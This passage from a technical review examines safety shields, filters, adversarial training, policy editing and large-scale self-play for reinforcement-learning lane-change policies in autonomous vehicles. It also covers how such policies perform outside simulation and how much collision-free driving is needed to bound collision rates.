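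The first of the study's two theorems states that replacing an unsafe action lowers the expected future cost. The proof assumes that the replacement leads to a lower cost immediately and at every later step, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The assumption could fail if slowing down on the ramp left the vehicle with too little road to merge.

The second theorem concerns the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ that enforces the cost limit. It states that training brings the multiplier to a value $\hat\lambda$ near an optimal value $\lambda^*$:

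$$\min_{\lambda^*}\lVert\lambda^*-\hat\lambda\rVert\le\chi\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{\mu}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits how far each policy update falls short of the best possible one, and $\chi$ and $\mu$ are constants. The bound doesn't include the number of training steps or a comparison with an unshielded policy, so it cannot show that shielding speeds up learning. According to the study, one source of $\epsilon$ is the shield's replacement actions, which are safe but not necessarily optimal, so by this bound the shield could make the result less accurate.

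The experiments give better evidence than the theorems. The table shows results from 400 drives in dense traffic after training in medium traffic. In multi-step learning, the training target is the sum of several real rewards and the network's estimate of later rewards.

| Method | Success | Collisions | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cost limit or shield | 94.5% | 1.0% | 0.44 |
| Cost limit | 97.2% | 0.3% | 0.23 |
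| Cost limit and shield | 98.3% | 1.0% | 0.02 |
| Cost limit, shield and multi-step learning | 99.0% | 0.3% | 0.02 |

The shield cut the average cost by more than 90 percent but did not reduce collisions. The cost also counts situations the shield was designed to avoid, such as running out of road or driving beside a car that blocks the merge. The collision rates correspond to about one and four collisions in 400 drives, too few to tell whether the shield made collisions more or less frequent.

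The policy also learned faster when the shield predicted further ahead, but the results varied more between random seeds. A medium setting of five steps worked best. Replacing the controller's prediction with a simpler one slowed learning and lowered the reward. Even the better prediction ignored tyre friction and other forces, so the researchers consider it unsuitable for precise control in highly dynamic conditions.

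Any of these comparisons can reverse when training is measured in computing time instead of steps. In the drone study, the filter made each step about five times slower. The version with filtering and safe starting states reached 80 percent of its final return in a tenth of the steps ordinary training needed, so it took about half as long. It passed a return of 200 in 40 percent as many steps, which took about twice as long. In the more detailed simulator that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used to prepare flights with a real drone, simulation took up most of the time per step, and ordinary training steps were only 13 percent faster than filtered ones.

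### Filter in training, in deployment or in both

The 2020 lane-change experiment covers the three options a designer has:

| Filter in use | Collisions caused in training | Result on test scenarios | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | None | Collisions in 23–27% | The policy never learned to avoid blocked actions |
| Deployment only | Yes | No collisions, about 87% of goals | The policy may chatter or get stuck |
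| Both | None | No collisions, 75–88% of goals | Slow training and dependence on the filter |

**Training only.** The drone experiments show that penalizing the safety filter's corrections can reduce dependence on the filter. The penalty was a weight $\alpha$ times the squared difference between the proposed and corrected actions. Returns typically varied by about 14 points, and the maximum possible return was 250.

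| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, best penalty for violating limits | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, $\alpha=0.1$ | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, $\alpha=1$ | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, $\alpha=10$ | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, $\alpha=100$ | 202 | 202 |

With a small penalty, the policy performed best with the filter and failed almost completely without it. With a penalty of 10 or more, removing the filter made no difference to the average return. Even then, the drone violated its limits without the filter, so a good return did not mean the policy was safe.

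*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for a simulated robot crossing a field of obstacles. After training with a filter alone, the robot succeeded in 98.8 percent of 1,000 tests with the filter and 38.7 percent without it. A robot trained without the filter or any extra safety reward succeeded in 51.4 percent. Training with both the filter and a penalty for unsafe proposals raised success without the filter to 92.7 percent, but the penalty alone raised it to 91.9 percent. The filter mainly made training safer and faster, and the policy learned from the penalty to avoid obstacles without the filter's help.

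Yang and colleagues also had a humanoid robot avoid obstacles and climb stairs without a filter. Omitting the filter suits a robot with limited computing power, but a failure rate of 7.3 percent in the simpler simulated task is far too high for lane changing.

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) tested a safety filter used only at deployment, on vehicles that changed lanes to join a platoon, a group of closely spaced automated vehicles. The researchers trained DQN, double DQN and PPO without a penalty for short times to collision, then added a filter that blocked any lane change with a time to collision under 2 seconds.

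In the densest platoon traffic, the filter cut collisions to between 0 and 0.1 percent, but the vehicles abandoned 2.8 to 8.3 percent of their attempts, including some risky ones that would have succeeded. Overall success ranged from 91.6 to 97.1 percent. The paper contrasts this with the 75 to 88 percent of goals reached in the 2020 experiment, but the tasks differed. A 2-second rule is also much more permissive than set-based prediction and gives no comparable guarantee.

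Keeping the filter during both training and deployment matches the conditions of the theorem. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also recommends this, arguing that a policy learns to "cooperate with the filter" and choose strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. The drone results support this, although the best return with the filter was only 2 percent higher than the best return from a policy trained without it.

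If the filter is slow, a designer could train without it and use it only for the final steps. At the speeds of the 2020 experiment, 3 million unmasked steps followed by 50,000 masked ones would take about 7 days instead of 63. Training would include both collisions and the filter's corrections, but the collisions would confine the first stage to a simulator. Krasowski and colleagues did not test this combination.

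### Leaning on a filter that is still there

A policy can depend on its filter in harmful ways even if the filter stays in place. Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, observed this in lane keeping on a simulated racetrack. Their shield blocks actions that are unsafe or that cannot be part of an optimal policy. On the track, it reversed the steering command if the car was more than halfway from the centre of the road to the edge and the policy steered further outwards. With the shield, the policy converged in 40 episodes, while an unshielded actor-critic algorithm struggled to find a solution.

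The researchers compared it with a shield calculated in advance from a formal specification. The policy trained with that shield stayed on the road but often let the car's momentum carry it very close to the right edge. They concluded that the policy used the shield "as a crutch" instead of learning the consequences of its actions. A third method checked each action by simulating it, but the simulations kept producing safe outcomes even when the car was dangerously near the edge.

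The reward may have encouraged the risky driving. It was 0 anywhere on the road and −200 off it, so the car received no penalty for driving along the edge as long as the shield kept it on the road. The precomputed shield also credited outcomes to the action the policy had proposed, whereas the new method credited the action the car carried out. The precomputed shield allowed only five steering actions, while the new method steered continuously. The comparison does not show how much each of these factors may have contributed.

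Politowicz and colleagues restrict their analysis to deterministic environments, and their shield guarantees a safe action for only a single step, so a car that turns too late can still slide off the road. The track had no other traffic, whose unpredictable movements would make driving at the limit of a filter more dangerous. The agent's dependence on the filter was not visible in the return, because a car at the edge earned as much as one in the centre. To detect such dependence in lane changing, researchers would have to record how often the filter intervenes and how small the remaining gaps are.

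## Performance in unfamiliar traffic and on real roads

Researchers usually test a lane-change policy in the simulator they trained it in. A policy that converges there can still cause collisions elsewhere, because its network has learned only from situations that the simulator produces and has to extrapolate in others.

### What changes outside the training simulator

Denser traffic alone can make a trained policy collide more often. *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Huang and Lv, 2023) trained policies in SUMO at one traffic density, then tested them with vehicles entering the road at twice the rate. A PPO policy collided in 13 percent of drives at the training density and 42 percent at the higher one.

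Sensor error also lowers performance. Alizadeh and colleagues trained a DQN policy with measurement errors of 5 percent. When the errors grew to 15 percent, its mean reward fell by 21 percent, while MOBIL's fell by about 31 percent. The study's evidence on traffic style is weaker, because its text and table captions contradict each other about which of the two policies was trained among cars that never changed lanes.

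Delay makes every measurement slightly out of date. If a car approaches from behind at a closing speed of 11 m/s and the data are 0.3 seconds old, the real gap is 3.3 metres shorter than the measured one. Vehicle dynamics matter even more. From 25 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 39 metres, but on snow, at 3 m/s², it needs 104 metres. A policy that learned what gaps to keep on a dry simulated road would brake far too late on snow.

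### Recorded cars that cannot react

Log replay seems to offer realistic traffic, but it misjudges lane changes because the recorded vehicles neither yield nor brake for the ego vehicle.

If the ego vehicle, travelling at 25 m/s, moves in 30 metres ahead of a recorded car travelling at 30 m/s, the recorded car keeps its speed and hits the ego vehicle six seconds later. A real driver could avoid the collision by braking at only 0.5 m/s², which would shrink the gap from 30 metres to 5.

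Replay can also make a bad lane change look safe. If the recorded driver slowed down to let the original vehicle in, that car slows down at the same moment in every replay. A policy that changes lanes then has an open gap, even if it gave the driver no reason to yield.

Every policy that Huang and colleagues tested crashed more often in replayed highway traffic than in their simulator. Their best policy's safety cost, a measure of short headways, rose from at most 0.16 to 0.73. This measure includes vehicles behind the ego vehicle, so part of the increase may come from recorded drivers who could not open a gap. A fairer test would count only collisions that the following car could not have prevented by braking moderately.

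### Simulated drivers that are too obliging

Vehicles controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) brake in response to the policy's car, which recorded cars cannot do, but they yield too readily. They follow their lanes, all react by the same formula and never compete for a gap, so a policy trained among them can learn to rely on their braking.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, tested policies among eight kinds of traffic in 1,000 highly interactive scenarios from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They trained a PPO policy by self-play, in which one network drives all the vehicles and learns from all their experiences. The policy caused almost no collisions among copies of itself. Its at-fault collision rate was about ten times higher among IDM vehicles and did not improve steadily over 100 billion steps, or about 300 years of simulated driving.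 The rate was highest in log replay.

The table shows scores out of 100. A scenario scores zero if the ego vehicle causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. PDM is a rule-based planner that cannot change lanes.

| Planner | Self-play traffic | IDM traffic | Log replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| PDM | 29.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| PDM with PPO | 59.4 | 48.5 | 41.7 |

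PPO scored 35 percent lower in log replay than in self-play traffic. But PDM, which never trained in any traffic, scored 29 percent lower, so much of PPO's drop probably reflects harder traffic. The collision rates are better evidence that PPO had adapted too closely to the vehicles it trained with. A self-play policy may rely on neighbouring vehicles to make room, as copies of itself do, but an IDM vehicle slows only for the vehicle ahead in its lane.

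The combined planner uses PDM until all 15 of PDM's proposed trajectories fail. It then simulates PPO's preferred actions for one second before choosing one. On nuPlan's standard test, the combined planner scored 98.4 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, compared with 91.5 for PPO alone.

### How a measurement error passes the safety test

A mask cannot correct for bad measurements, because it applies its formula to the measured gap and speeds. Assuming a braking rate of 8 m/s² and a reaction time of one second, the safe distance for a lane change at 25 m/s in front of a car approaching at 36 m/s is 78 metres. If the actual gap is 72 metres, the mask should block the lane change.

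Now suppose the sensors underestimate the approaching car's speed by 5 percent, at 34.2 m/s. The formula then gives

$$\frac{34.2^2-25^2}{2\times 8}+34.2\times 1\approx 68\text{ m}$$

and the lane change passes. The calculation is correct, but its result is wrong for the real situation. For small errors, the required gap changes by

$$\Delta d_{\text{safe}}\approx\left(\frac{v_f}{a_{\max}}+t_{\text{react}}\right)\Delta v_f$$

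where $v_f$ is the follower's speed. Here that is 5.5 metres for every 1 m/s of error, so a speed error can do more harm than an error of a few metres in position.

Repeating the test makes an unsafe lane change more likely to pass. Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s with a gap of 21 metres, 4 metres less than the safe distance. If the speed measurement has a standard deviation of 1 m/s, the lane change passes the test about 16 percent of the time. If the policy proposes it every second for ten seconds and the errors are independent, it has an 82 percent chance of passing at least once.

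Engineers can allow for measurement error in the test by assuming the largest error they expect. If the speed could be wrong by 1 m/s and the gap by 2 metres, the required gap in the first example rises from 78 to 85.5 metres. The test then rejects some lane changes that would have been safe. The larger margin doesn't help if the sensors miss the approaching car altogether, because the mask then treats the lane as empty.

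### Training against an adversary

He and colleagues combined a safety mask with training against disturbances. A second network, the adversary, looks for the disturbance $\Delta$ that harms the policy $\pi$ most, while the policy learns to do well despite it:

$$\max_\pi\min_\Delta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t+\beta J_\Delta\right],\qquad J_\Delta=(\alpha-1)J_o+\alpha J_d$$

$J_o$ measures how much a small change in the observations alters the policy's action probabilities. Since $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, the coefficient of $J_o$ is negative, so the adversary makes this change as large as it can. $J_d$ represents disturbed vehicle dynamics by averaging Q-values under weights that the adversary chooses. The weight $\beta$ sets how much the disturbances count. Both disturbances act through the learning objective, while the simulated cars drive normally during training.

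The mask uses a version of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety that limits how abruptly the vehicle starts to brake, with longer distances for lane changes. The table shows the share of test drives with a collision. In the attacked drives, the adversary altered the policy's observations. OARL is an earlier method that trains against false observations but has no mask.

| Method | Training density | Double density | Training density, attacked | Double density, attacked |
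|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3QN | 10% | 28% | 47% | 62% |
| PPO | 13% | 42% | 90% | 99% |
| SAC | 3% | 7% | 41% | 64% |
| OARL | 7% | 22% | 7% | 16% |
| Adversary and mask | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After adversarial training, false observations barely affected OARL, but its collision rate still tripled in denser traffic. The mask probably accounts for most of the remaining improvement, but He et al. did not test it without the adversary, so their results cannot separate the two effects.

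The zero collision rates under attack also call for caution. The paper defines the mask's input as the ordinary state, not the altered one, so the mask may have received accurate measurements while the policy received false ones. If so, the experiment does not cover the speed error in the example above. The averages are also consistent with 500 drives per condition, and zero collisions in 500 drives would still be compatible with a true collision rate of up to 0.6 percent.

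The mask forbids braking when the car behind is too close, although Responsibility-Sensitive Safety makes the rear driver responsible for that gap. This rule could be dangerous on a real road. With a tailgater behind, a slow truck ahead and both neighbouring lanes blocked, the mask only lets the car keep its current speed.

He and colleagues also tested the highway policies on a motorway ramp without further training. Without attacks, all five methods merged successfully in 96 to 100 percent of drives. PPO succeeded in 98 percent, although it had collided often on the highway at the same density. It drove at only 17 m/s on the ramp, compared with 30 m/s on the highway, which may explain much of the difference.

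### Recoverability policy editing

Adversarial training produces a new policy. Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, instead keep an existing policy and correct it only where it is heading for an accident. Their method divides traffic situations into three groups:

- In the feasible set, the original policy will stay safe indefinitely.
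- In the recoverable set, the original policy will eventually fail, but a correction can bring the vehicle back to the feasible set.
- In all other states, no correction can do so.

The edited policy is

$$\pi_r(s)=\pi(s)+g(s)\,\delta(s)$$

where $\pi$ is the unchanged original policy, $\delta$ a learned correction and $g$ a gate that is either 0 or 1. The gate is 1 only in the recoverable set, so the vehicle otherwise drives exactly as before.

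To find the recoverable set, the method gives each state a value $G$. It is 1 in the feasible set and 0 in unsafe states, and elsewhere it follows from the best next state:

$$G(s)=\beta\max_a G\bigl(f(s,a)\bigr)$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the next state and $\beta$ is a discount factor below 1. With $\beta=0.99$, a state ten steps from recovery has a value of 0.90, and a state from which recovery is impossible has a value of 0. Maximising $G$ therefore produces the fastest safe recovery.

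The definition depends on the original policy. In Guan and Li's example of a highway with an on-ramp and roadworks, a suitable policy could drive safely from some positions on the ramp. The method does not address these positions because the vehicle cannot get from them to a place where the original policy would drive safely.

Guan and Li prove that the edited policy stays safe as long as every disturbance leaves the vehicle in the feasible or recoverable set. The proof assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state, and that both sets are known exactly. In practice, neural networks estimate the sets. One network, trained on simulated drives of limited length, predicts whether the original policy will fail and outputs a score $F$ between 0 and 1. The gate opens when $F$ is below 0.3 and the estimate of $G$ is at least 0.1, and it closes when $F$ exceeds 0.9. PPO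 trains the correction, with a reward of 1 for each successful return.

The method was tested in 1,708 nuPlan scenarios, where "unsafe" means a collision or leaving the road. For comparison, reinforcement learning was also used to retrain all the weights of the original policy.

| Result | Original policy | Fully retrained policy | Edited policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe scenarios made safe, of 244 | – | 111 | 117 |
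| Safe scenarios still safe, of 1,464 | 1,464 | 871 | 1,451 |
| All unsafe scenarios, of 1,708 | 244 | 726 | 140 |

Editing the policy fixed 48 percent of the unsafe scenarios but caused 13 new failures, for a net reduction of 43 percent. The vehicle was still unsafe in 8 percent of all scenarios. Full retraining fixed almost as many scenarios but tripled the total number of failures. The retraining data included only scenarios in which the original policy had failed, so adding ordinary driving might have prevented some of the new failures.

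The intervention rates show where the estimates were inadequate. The gate never opened in about 42 of the 244 unsafe scenarios. In about 85 others, it opened but the vehicle still failed. It also opened in about 85 of the originally safe scenarios, and 13 of those became unsafe. The guarantee for exact sets therefore does not hold for the networks.

In one of Guan and Li's scenarios, a car enters the ego vehicle's path from the side. Three corrections, lasting 2.1 seconds in total, make the ego vehicle speed up and pass with 0.53 metres to spare. Without either of the first two, it collides. The other car follows its recorded path, so the test cannot show how its driver would have reacted to a vehicle accelerating across its path.

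### Self-play over 1.6 billion kilometres

Other researchers have asked whether enough simulated driving makes such corrections unnecessary. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published test, in which a PPO policy trained for 1.6 billion kilometres in Apple's Gigaflow simulator. The run took less than ten days on eight graphics processors and used no human driving data or safety filter.

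Two design choices address problems that slow down smaller training runs. Most steps in a long run are ordinary driving and teach the policy almost nothing, so the program discards up to 80 percent of steps and keeps those that went better or worse than the critic predicted. The program also gives each simulated driver different reward weights, so some drive cautiously and others run red lights. The policy cannot observe which kind of driver it is facing.

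The policy took a long time to learn to merge. In one test, an obstruction forced several highway lanes into one. After 1 billion training steps, the vehicles avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After 10 billion steps, those on the left sometimes got through too. After 100 billion steps, or 90 million kilometres, all the vehicles merged without incident in 100 trials. A shorter training run could have appeared to converge before the policy had learned to merge reliably.

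The failure rates depend heavily on the test:

| Test | Amount of driving | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow's own traffic | Long drives | One incident per 3 million km or more |
| nuPlan | 1,118 scenarios | 15 collisions (1.3%) |
| Waymax | 44,097 scenarios | 187 collisions (0.4%) |

For the first test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reduced the random disturbances, had the vehicles make decisions more often and set all drivers to put safety first. The result therefore describes how unusually careful drivers perform among similarly careful drivers.

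Each Waymax scenario covers less than 100 metres, so the whole test covers less than 4,410 kilometres, and there was at least one collision per 24 kilometres. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute nearly all of these collisions to the benchmark. In 42 percent, the scenario began with a collision already under way, typically with a pedestrian. In another 56 percent, an IDM vehicle made the collision unavoidable, for example by swerving into the ego vehicle. They judged five collisions avoidable and the policy's fault. Those five amount to at least one per 880 kilometres, although the scenarios contain far more conflicts than normal driving.

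Variety in the training roads may matter as much as distance. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares self-play policies trained on different numbers of maps:

| Training maps | At-fault collisions, IDM traffic | At-fault collisions, log replay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 46.2% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 29.9% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | 7.6% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 4.1% |
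| 50,000 | 3.8% | 4.9% |

The rate stopped falling after 10,000 maps. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions in IDM traffic from 28.9 to 16.8 percent, while three hours cut them only to 21.8 percent.

*TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) added roadworks, crashed vehicles, jaywalkers and separate dynamics for cars and trucks, all of which Gigaflow lacked. Its policy has no fallback planner and came first on two nuPlan-based benchmarks, the standard nuPlan test and InterPlan, which contains harder interactions. Distelzweig and colleagues consider the standard test so easy that lane following with collision checks nearly solves it. The policy also drove on the left in cities with left-hand traffic without specific instruction.

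Self-play training worked less well in a smaller project. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, for later use in that city. They fell short of Gigaflow on two benchmarks, ignored stop signs and relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. Very large and varied training runs have made unfiltered policies much better, but none of these tests shows that the policies can drive safely among human drivers without a filter.

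### Reinforcement learning in real vehicles

The evidence from real vehicles consists mostly of demonstrations. *DriveZero* (2026) reports the one closest to ordinary use, in which a small fleet running a self-play policy drove in dense traffic on an urban road. The developers prepared the policy for sensor error by adding recorded output from the vehicles' perception systems to the training data and widely randomising the simulation. The demonstration shows that such a policy can drive in real traffic, but not how often it fails.

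*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) describes tests of a full-size autonomous truck on a snow-covered track, where it followed other vehicles and dealt with one that overtook it. Its driving policy had learned from recorded data, without exploration. The paper calls this evidence qualitative.

A reinforcement learning agent can be trained in a real vehicle if a human is ready to take over. In *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), the vehicle drove almost at random for the first 10,000 steps and the human intervened often. Takeovers rose again at about 50,000 steps, when the researchers added pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle completed its route on its own. The human acted as the safety filter, so the method depends on that person reacting in time, and this is harder at highway speed.

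Laboratory tests leave out many of the difficulties of real roads. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) includes a real lane change past a slow vehicle, but a motion-capture system supplied the vehicles' positions 200 times a second. He and colleagues tested their policies on a small wheeled robot in an empty space of 8 by 8 metres. When given false observations, all five SAC policies and four of the five PPO policies turned off their straight course, while the five policies with the adversary and mask continued straight. The test measured resistance to false observations but not the safety of a lane change, because no other vehicle was present.

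At least one company uses reinforcement learning for a commercial product. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PlusAI explains that it trains its autonomous trucks this way for rare combinations of events, such as a hesitant driver on a ramp and sudden braking ahead. This description of training does not show how safe the trucks are on the road.

### How far a vehicle must drive without a collision

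A collision-free test gives an upper limit on the collision rate, and the limit depends on the distance. If collisions occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per kilometre, the chance of none in $n$ kilometres is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence:

$$\lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, the true collision rate could still be as high as one per million kilometres after 3 million kilometres without a collision. If one collision occurs, the test must cover about 4.7 million kilometres to establish the same limit.

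Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers, and one crash per 24,800 kilometres from a study in San Francisco. An automated vehicle would need to drive about 2.5 million kilometres without a collision to show a rate below the first figure, and 74,000 kilometres to show a rate below the second. The choice of human benchmark therefore changes the required distance by a factor of 33.

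One vehicle averaging 50 km/h would need 60,000 hours, or nearly seven years of nonstop driving, to cover 3 million kilometres. A hundred vehicles driving eight hours a day would need 75 days. Simulating the same distance in Gigaflow costs less than 15 dollars, but the limit then applies only to Gigaflow's traffic.

Showing that a policy causes at most one collision per 100,000 lane changes requires 300,000 lane changes without a collision. Hoel and colleagues' trained truck policy changed lanes about 0.6 times a minute, so it would need more than 8,000 hours of driving to make that many.

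Large fleets can reach such totals. Waymo (2026) reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles, or about 320 million kilometres. If a particular type of collision had never happened over that distance, its rate would be below about one per 107 million kilometres. The total describes Waymo's whole driving system, so it is not evidence for reinforcement learning by itself.

The rule also assumes that the policy and the driving conditions stay the same. Three million kilometres of driving on dry motorways give no useful limit for driving in snow. Retraining the policy can also introduce new failures. In Guan and Li's study, it did so in 593 scenarios that had previously been safe.
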